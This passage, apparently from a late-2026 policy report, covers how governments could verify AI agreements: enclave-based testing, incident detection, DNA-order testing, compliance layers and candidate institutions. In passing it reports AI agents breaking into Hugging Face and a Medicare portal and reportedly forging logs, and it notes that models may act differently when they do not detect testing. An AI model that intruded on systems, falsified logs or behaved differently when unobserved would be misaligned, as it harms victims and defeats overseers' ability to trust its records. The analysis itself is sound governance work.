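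In November 2026 Trask and colleagues reported the first test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was tested on questions about weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers, drawn from a reserve that no model had ever processed. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own private questions on the same model, so a government body has now used the method on a commercial model.

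A rival government would not accept this version, though. Google developed the model, owned the cloud service it ran on, and used its own service to sign and check the report on the enclave's software. AVERI agreed to go ahead without inspecting all of the code, because some of it was proprietary. The test also ran on a single chip, while the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues say that the extra computing is now a smaller obstacle than the legal agreements and code review.

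The steps that matter most between rivals have not yet been put into practice. The researchers do not describe a way to check that the weights in the enclave were the ones serving Google's customers, and nobody has built the neutral data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the traffic into and out of a group of AI chips, which would help with step 6. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that could prove a developer ran automated tests at regular intervals during training.

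Hidden questions also create a risk for the developer, because a rival could submit its own weapons problems as a "test" and read the model's answers. Letting only a score leave the enclave would prevent this, but an AI grader would then have to mark the answers inside, and AI graders often disagreed with people in earlier joint exercises. Harack and colleagues suggest developing ways to prove that secret test code does what its owner claims. Even a fully verified test can't show how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being tested.

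### Would anyone notice a hidden incident?

Victims sometimes notice, as Hugging Face did, but Services Australia missed the break-in at its Medicare portal.

Cloud providers have some independent evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates their billing and technical records as usable now, because providers already log chip-hours, power and network traffic for commercial reasons. Software can use such signals to identify AI training with 95% accuracy, although nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. The records could help check a developer's account, for example by confirming that the computing stopped when the developer claims to have shut the agents down, but they would not reveal that an agent had broken into a hospital. They also don't cover developers that own their data centres.

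States can also estimate how many incidents go unreported by comparing reports from independent sources. Robert Trager of Oxford University argued that both developers and computing providers should report internationally, so that governments could detect attempts to avoid domestic rules (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024)). Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year, while victims and cloud providers separately find 20, of which 10 are also in the developers' reports. That means the developers reported half of the incidents that others found. If that rate holds for all incidents, the true total is about 80, and about 30 are in neither set of reports, though developers may know of them.

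Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. For AI, the estimate is probably too low, because spectacular incidents are more likely than subtle ones to appear on both lists. The method also requires enough detail to match reports between the lists, which California's anonymised annual summary may not provide.

Employees may be the best source on incidents that leave no trace outside the company. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes whistleblower protection among its mechanisms and warns that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes are ready to use but may not work, since much depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If 50 employees know and each has an independent 2% chance of speaking up within a year, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If only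 five know, it is 10%. In practice the chances are not independent, because employees influence each other and fear may keep a whole team silent.

International whistleblowing has an extra problem, because if an employee tells a foreign official about a hidden incident, their government may treat them as a spy. An agreement would have to name an office that employees may lawfully contact and limit what they may disclose. Even then, an employee in an authoritarian country would be taking a serious risk.

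### How fast can a victim identify an attacker?

Checking data centres does little to enforce limits on cyber operations. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and they warn that small uses could go undetected within the sensors' margin of error. An AI agent that breaks into a power company may need very little computing power. Harack and colleagues think robust agreements on making cyber weapons are infeasible because states can develop and stockpile the weapons in secret. Governments would have to rely on reports from victims, computer logs and intelligence.

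Those can take days, as at Hugging Face, or years, as with the alleged Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure.

How quickly a victim needs to identify an attacker depends on what it wants to do. It needs an answer within hours to stop an attack or prevent a mistaken retaliation. Punishment can wait for months while investigators gather evidence. An agreement can set a deadline for developers to start searching their logs, but not for identifying the attacker.

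Cryptographic commitments could make those logs more trustworthy. If a developer sent a hash of its logs to an outside office every hour, it could not quietly rewrite them after a complaint. That would have been useful at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents reportedly forged logs. A hash can't reveal an entry that was false from the start, so the developer would also need to record the agents' activity on machines the agents can't reach. None of this helps against an attacker who downloads a model and runs it privately.

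### Test orders for DNA

DNA screening is much easier to check because an inspector doesn't need access to the company. The inspector can pose as a customer and order DNA that a careful supplier should refuse but that nobody could use to cause harm.

Suppose 10% of suppliers don't screen orders. An order to a randomly chosen supplier has a 90% chance of going to one that does. The chance that 22 such orders all go to suppliers that screen is 0.9²², or about 10%, so the orders have about a 90% chance of reaching at least one supplier that doesn't.

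| Share of suppliers that don't screen | Orders needed for a 90% chance of reaching one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 11 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 5% | 45 |
| 1% | 230 |

The calculation assumes that each order is equally likely to go to any supplier, including one the inspector has already tried. If there are only 50 suppliers and the inspector never tries the same one twice, 22 orders have a 95% chance of reaching at least one of the five that don't screen.

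A bad supplier may recognise a test order and refuse it for show. If such suppliers recognise half the test orders, the chance of catching at least one supplier falls from 90% to 68%. To make the tests harder to recognise, inspectors would need believable customers and orders that change often.

Even suppliers that screen their orders make mistakes. If they wrongly accept 5% of test orders, a round of 22 test orders will produce about one failure on average. A single failure should therefore lead to more test orders before anyone accuses the supplier.

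A sample of 22 can show that a country has a problem, but to find every company responsible, inspectors have to test each supplier. This is affordable if there are only a few hundred. Inspectors also need a complete list of suppliers, since they can't test one they don't know about.

Test orders can't detect a government secretly making a biological weapon in its own laboratories. The difficulty of detecting such work contributed to the failure of the 2001 protocol.

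### How ready are the tools?

Several studies have examined how to check compliance with limits on large-scale AI development, which is a harder task. The areas above require such checks only in part. Governments would need them to find out whether a rival has secretly trained a powerful model and never tested it, or has broken a limit on what developers may build.

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation RAND, divide the task into four checks. The declared models and their outputs must be what the developer claims. They must pass the agreed tests. Known data centres must not be doing undeclared work, and there must be no hidden data centres. The researchers then propose six layers of evidence:

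| Layer | What it would provide | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records of what each chip ran | Some versions are common, but serious security problems remain |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, to compare with declared work | Some could fit existing chips, but the strongest need new hardware |
| Sensors | Readings such as power use, to compare with declared work | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain |
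| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Ready, with unclear effectiveness |
| Interviews | Contradictions between staff accounts | Has precedents, with unclear effectiveness |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the other side's help | Has precedents, but others can't easily check it |

A government that wants to cheat will exploit whichever of the four checks is weakest. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations in known data centres but only 30% of those in hidden ones, a determined government would use a hidden one and face a 30% chance of being caught. Extra layers of checks help if they are independent. Three independent layers that each catch half of all violations would together catch about 88%.

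The studies disagree about how soon states could verify compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that governments with enough political will could probably verify many agreements, even if they needed to do so very soon. Harack and colleagues think governments can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Ansari finds that the hardware most needed for treaties is the least mature. Chips that count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, by an estimate Ansari cites, and another four years to become widespread.

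Part of the difference comes from what each study proposes to verify. The institute's draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would restrict the scale of training and halt dangerous advances, and it includes switching off chips that inspectors can't verify. Checking that a chip is off is much easier than checking, without learning the owner's secrets, that it runs only permitted software. Harack and colleagues want the more detailed check, and prefer devices outside the AI chip because engineers might build and install them within months.

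They also disagree about how far to rely on evidence from people. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence as three separate layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. Harack and colleagues consider evidence from personnel too unreliable to support an agreement on its own, though quick to set up and useful alongside other methods. Relying on personnel alone seems safer when a project employs thousands of people than when only five loyal officials share the secret.

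The search for hidden computing may fail first. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that most concentrate on facilities inspectors already know about. It cites the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but located the facilities for only 15% of them, though it looked only for large sites. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 leading chips. As dangerous work comes to need fewer chips, inspectors would have to search many more buildings that look ordinary. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, and say their proposals should work even if developers can spread training across many small sites.

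### Does verification have to come first?

Some people think an agreement that nobody can check is not worth signing. When an interviewer asked Vice-President Vance whether the United States would pause dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too (AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*). Harack and colleagues argue more generally that if states can't detect cheating, an agreement will probably have little effect on what they do. The Soviet biological weapons programme is the obvious example.

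Others argue that modest agreements can work without formal checks, because breaches come to light or because each side gains by complying. Governments have recently acted as if this were true. ChinaTechNews quoted both governments' wording for the US-China incident channel, and neither version includes any means of checking compliance. According to the US government, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of military AI. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

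A simple calculation shows when each claim holds. Suppose a government gains *G* by cheating in secret and loses *L* if others catch it in time to respond. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of being caught in time is greater than *G*/*L*. If *L* is 10, that chance must exceed 10% when *G* is 1 and 80% when *G* is 8. No checks are needed if a government would rather comply whatever its rival does.

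By this measure, a promise to keep AI models away from terrorists needs few or no checks, and a promise to report incidents needs more. A promise to give up a powerful cyber capability needs by far the most, because *G* is largest in that case.

Many breaches come to light, but often late. Moscow took 13 years to admit the military's role in the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, and OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare break-in in its own records. Discovery that late may still help improve a reporting system, but it would be far too late for a state to counter a rival's secret military advantage. Inflated test results might never come to light, because outsiders who see only the published score have nothing to compare it with.

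Demanding very strong verification can also prevent a useful agreement. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that these figures reflected how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept, rather than science. The talks on a complete ban failed. The two countries then signed a treaty that banned only the tests they could monitor from outside, which left out underground tests because those required inspections.

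Daley also warns that better monitoring can make agreement harder. The same data that reveals a forbidden training run may also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power. If the country restricts the data for this reason, its rival becomes less certain and asks for more access, which increases the fear of spying.

The cost of monitoring can also limit how long an agreement lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier development in which cooperation can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can advance faster and the other has less time to respond. In Gan's example, cooperation is sustainable for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the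 start. The exact figures depend on assumed values and leave out the harm from exposing secrets, which Daley considers central. A notification channel or a DNA screening rule doesn't face the same time limit, because neither requires a country to hold back its own AI development.

Governments can therefore start with promises that require little sacrifice or are easy to check, and develop better tools before they make riskier ones. Bucknall and colleagues cite a precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods for checking nuclear agreements. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete verification system for AI early, with the authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want to.

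Some of this work has begun outside government. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Chinese and Western researchers published in November 2026, examines the options. The American think tank IFP wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. A cheap first experiment would be to repeat the Gemini test with an open model and public questions, so neither country would risk revealing secrets. Engineers from each side could then try to swap the model, leak the questions or fake the result while the other side tried to detect it.

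## Which institutions could run these arrangements?

In December 2026 no institution could do all the work these arrangements require for both the United States and China: writing the tests, answering urgent messages at night and organising the inspections. The bodies that include both countries have few technical staff and little authority over AI, and the most capable testing group does not include China.

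### What each job requires

| Job | Staff | Secrecy | Speed | Authority | Must the US and China both belong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing test methods | Many specialists | Low for public tasks, high for cyber and biology | Months | None, if governments adopt the methods themselves | It would help |
| Passing on incident warnings | A few people on call at all hours | High at first | Hours | Enough to question governments | Yes |
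| Agreeing red lines | Diplomats with technical advisers | Low | A year or more, then regular updates | Consent of the governments involved | Yes, for limits on what models can do |
| Checking compliance | Many specialists | Very high | Weeks | A right to enter or test | Yes |

Membership matters because two countries have most of the computing power. According to Tabassi and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. A body that included every country except these two would cover only about 10% of that computing power.

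The need for secrecy favours national institutes. CAISI, the American testing centre, announced agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and it already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. An international body would need the same trust from developers while employing people from countries that spy on each other.

### How do the existing bodies compare?

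| Body | Are the US and China both in it? | Work on these topics in 2026 | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | No, China is outside | First guidance for outside testers | Test methods |
| OECD | No, China is outside | Updated a voluntary reporting form for AI companies | A common format for incidents |
| G7 | No, China is outside | Leaders discussed sharing incidents | Starting projects among allies |
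| UN scientific panel | Its experts serve as individuals | A preliminary report and a brief on misbehaving agents | Lessons from past incidents |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Yes | Two days of discussion | Consulting everyone |
| ISO/IEC | Yes, through national standards bodies | No known test for dangerous abilities | Methods that have stopped changing |
| US-China channel | Only those two | Agreed, but not known to be working | Warnings between the two |

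The G7 can bring national leaders and AI executives together, but it did little with that access at its June summit in Évian. The leaders had lunch with AI executives, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They discussed incident sharing, but their most detailed AI commitments were about protecting children online. Their final texts didn't mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's scheme for companies to report how they manage AI risks, although officials had updated it a month earlier.

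The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts come from every region and serve independently of their governments and employers (United Nations, 2026). In their preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, they warned that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. They also said that governments need evidence to act but may not get clear evidence until it is too late. The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The panel therefore won't propose red lines, but rival governments may accept its findings more readily.

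The panel has also begun to study incidents. In September it described how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Its account appeared about two months after the break-in, which is far too late for a warning but reasonable for an investigation. The panel can't demand a company's logs, so it would need new powers to investigate incidents as air accident investigators do.

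The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It was the first international AI forum to bring all 193 UN members together with companies, scientists and campaigners. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) explain that governments don't negotiate there and that the UN gave it no new money from its regular budget. Camelli and de Mooij still want it to produce a roadmap that includes a common framework for testing frontier models and templates for countries to recognise each other's rules. That is a lot to ask of a two-day meeting, and the Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the panel's mandate lasts three years.

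ISO/IEC standards are voluntary, but they influence regulation because World Trade Organization rules generally require governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, with exceptions that include national security. However, a new ISO standard usually takes about three years to develop. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about 200-fold in that time. ISO/IEC is therefore better placed to standardise how testers record their settings than to set a limit on models' hacking ability.

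Close allies can act faster. In October, Britain and Canada agreed to share information on frontier AI risks and to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Such agreements work well between allies, but they don't include China.

### What do governments want?

The Trump administration opposes any international body that could write rules for AI. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes the White House adviser Michael Kratsios as saying in February, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

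Washington is still open to some cooperation. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, sees "potential benefits" in working with partners on some issues, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Washington agreed to the incident channel with China. In June, it also persuaded 34 countries to sign a joint statement on the opportunities of AI, at a summit of Pax Silica, its initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI.

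The US government is understandably concerned about fairness. American companies would bear much of the burden of any worldwide limit on frontier models, and most of the governments voting on it would have no frontier developer to restrain. This concern is a weaker reason to reject shared incident reporting, because the United States would receive warnings as well as send them.

China's vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, told a G20 meeting in September that China supports the UN as the main channel for setting AI standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that Beijing does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. Supporting oversight in principle commits China to little while the UN has no plan to inspect Chinese data centres.

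China is also building a separate organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. China presents it as a way to help other countries develop their own AI. No Western countries and few African ones have signed. Some experts at a discussion organised by Tabassi and colleagues saw it as more about optics than clear commitments, and suggested that China had helped other countries more by releasing open models.

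The European Union prefers binding rules, and its AI Act already applies to foreign companies that sell there. In Geneva, the European Commission's representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. But the EU is hedging, since it has also delayed some of its own rules and joined Pax Silica.

Many lower-income countries want a voice in the rules and access to the technology. Camelli and de Mooij report that 118 countries are excluded from existing international initiatives on AI governance and more than 150 have no AI computing hubs. In the over 1,500 written submissions that organisers received before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The published ranking doesn't separate rich governments from poor ones, but the priority makes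 sense for a country with few specialists, because a duty to report AI incidents has little effect if nobody in the government can investigate them.

Some AI companies want more international cooperation than Washington does. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring capabilities and systems for reporting incidents quickly. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, along with ways for states to assess frontier models (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). Anthropic had also proposed a global AI body similar to the one that about twenty countries requested that week (Hallas's *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (2026)).

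### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency at the Miami summit in December 2026. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed that G20 members agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office, in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), lists four principles:

- **Human control.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
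- **Disclosure.** Developers tell governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent checks.** Outside experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- **Public benefit.** AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham suggested that the outside experts could work inside AI companies (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit. Leaders will then have almost a year to negotiate before they meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026).

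The compact does not yet have a legal form, an institution to run it or a deadline for incident reports. Burnham called the principles the start of a conversation. They leave open whether a developer would have to warn a foreign government, the kind of warning Australia needed after the Medicare break-in. Independent checks also depend on what the experts are allowed to publish. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned Burnham, said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

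The G20 is attractive because its members include the United States, China, the EU, India and the African Union, but it can't compel any of them. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington planned to use its G20 presidency to press members not to create new bodies for overseeing AI.

The United States got much of what it wanted when G20 innovation ministers met in North Carolina in September. In their joint statement, the ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". They left room for international discussions but did not mention incident reporting or red lines. They also encouraged work on "measurement science for AI", which is close to what the Network does.

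Parts of the compact could therefore fit within what the United States has already accepted. AISI could present its standards as measurement science, and the US-China channel gives Britain a precedent for sharing incidents. Independent checks inside American companies will probably be much harder to agree on. The Miami summit had not taken place by 5 December, and neither the United States nor China appeared to have endorsed the compact. Krasodomski (2026) points out in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs both countries.

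The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board in April 2009, less than seven months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, to watch for risks across the financial system. The board has no founding treaty and can't fine anyone, but American and Chinese officials both take part. In 2026 its chair told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. A similar small board for AI could collect incident reports and review how governments handle them.

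But governments created that board in the middle of a crisis. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that an AI crisis could create a similar opportunity, and recommends preparing treaty texts and red lines beforehand. This would take little work relative to how useful it could be in a crisis. The texts would need to be modular, as the paper suggests, because nobody knows whether the crisis will involve a cyberattack, a pathogen or something else.

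### Models from aviation, nuclear energy and finance

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits governments to check whether their aviation regulators have adequate laws, trained inspectors and working licensing systems. The agency can't ground planes, but other governments can use its findings to keep a country's airlines out. In 2015 it publicly raised a serious safety concern about Thailand. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand reformed its regulator and rechecked its airlines, and the agency withdrew the warning in 2017.

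*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues, proposes an AI version of the aviation system. An international body would certify countries whose AI regulation meets agreed standards. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries AI chips. The auditors would mostly examine laws and regulators, so they would need far fewer company secrets than model inspectors would. But officials can stop a foreign plane when it lands, whereas anyone can download an open model from abroad. AI regulators also have very few accident investigations to draw on, compared with decades of them in aviation.

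In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman and two other OpenAI leaders suggested that the world might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most powerful AI projects. The agency's inspectors measure nuclear material to check whether any is missing, using about 8 kilograms of plutonium as the benchmark for one bomb. Countries that accept inspections gain access to civilian nuclear technology, and the agency's board can report violations to the UN Security Council.

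This system has failed badly at times. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991 because they mainly visited sites that Iraq had declared. North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later.

A bigger problem for AI is who has to accept inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires them in countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept some voluntarily. Copying this arrangement for AI would exempt the United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers, from mandatory inspections. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium because they are scarce and physical, but inspectors can count them only if they know where the chips are.

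The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 launched in 1989 to fight money laundering, shows how much a body can do without a treaty. Its members review each other's laws and publish lists of countries with serious failings, and banks then treat customers there as riskier. In a study for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021) estimated that even its milder "grey list" reduced capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The group blacklisted 23 countries and territories in 2000 and 2001, and all of them had changed enough to leave the list by 2006.

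AI has a partial equivalent, because many countries depend on foreign chips, cloud computing and models. The American export decision that cut off access to Anthropic's newest models in June made this dependence obvious. Afterwards, many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models, according to participants in the discussion that Tabassi and colleagues organised. But the United States holds most of this leverage, and a country that loses access can turn to open Chinese models.

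None of the three models gives other countries much power over the United States or China. In 2016 the Financial Action Task Force gave the United States its lowest mark for transparency about who owns companies, but did not blacklist it. Congress passed a law to fix the problem in 2021, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in 2025. A certification body for AI would be more useful for keeping developers from moving to a country with no rules, because a small country would probably give up a few AI companies rather than lose its supply of chips.

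### A small club or everyone?

Small groups can work quickly. The financial task force began with 16 members and wrote its 40 recommendations in about nine months. Talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, which nearly every country has joined, have continued on and off since the 1990s.

Governments often start with a small group, partly because consensus is harder to reach in a large one. If every member can block a decision and each has an independent 2% chance of doing so, a group of ten would agree 82% of the time and a group of 193 only 2% of the time. Real objections aren't independent, though, and large bodies can vote instead of waiting for consensus.

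A club that makes rules for non-members has less legitimacy. Most of the 23 jurisdictions on the Financial Action Task Force's old blacklist had no seat in the group, and they complied because they needed foreign banks. Countries would have less reason to comply with an AI club if they could easily download a capable model. The club would also need their help, because victims of AI-enabled break-ins can be anywhere and testers need speakers of many languages to check safeguards.

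The UN can sometimes act quickly for everyone, because the Security Council's 15 members can pass resolutions that bind every country. A resolution like the Council's 2004 resolution on terrorists and biological weapons could require governments to outlaw using AI to make such weapons and to ensure that developers take precautions against it. This would fit Amodei's idea of a narrow agreement, and Washington and Beijing both want to keep dangerous models from terrorists. It would not work for limits on American or Chinese laboratories, because either government could veto them.

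The most practical approach is probably to divide the work:

- **Test methods.** The Network continues to develop them and invites Chinese institutes to join exercises that use public tasks. ISO/IEC standardises the parts that have stopped changing.
- **Urgent warnings.** The United States and China use their own channel. Other countries exchange the names of duty officers, who can be reached at any hour.
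- **Lessons from incidents.** The UN panel studies serious cases after the emergency and publishes its findings for every government.
- **Red lines.** A small group that includes the United States and China drafts them, and the UN opens them to everyone. Lower-income countries get help with testing and security in return for joining.
- **Compliance.** Auditors start with national regulators, which is less intrusive than inspecting models or data centres.

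Messages can get lost between institutions, as OpenAI's warning to Australia nearly did. If a warning has to pass through four offices and each forwards it promptly 90% of the time, it arrives promptly only 66% of the time. The first office should therefore send it directly to the victim's government and copy in the others.

Rival groups could also develop incompatible tests. In July 2026 a Chinese government research academy launched an international initiative on evaluating AI models and invited organisations everywhere to pool their tests. The Network and the Chinese initiative could keep their results partly comparable by using some of the same public tasks in their tests.

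One participant in the discussion that Tabassi and colleagues organised thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions. Such coordination would help the major powers avoid duplicated work, but a government with three AI specialists still couldn't attend every meeting. Neighbouring countries could share a regional office that follows the technical work, receives warnings and represents them in negotiations.
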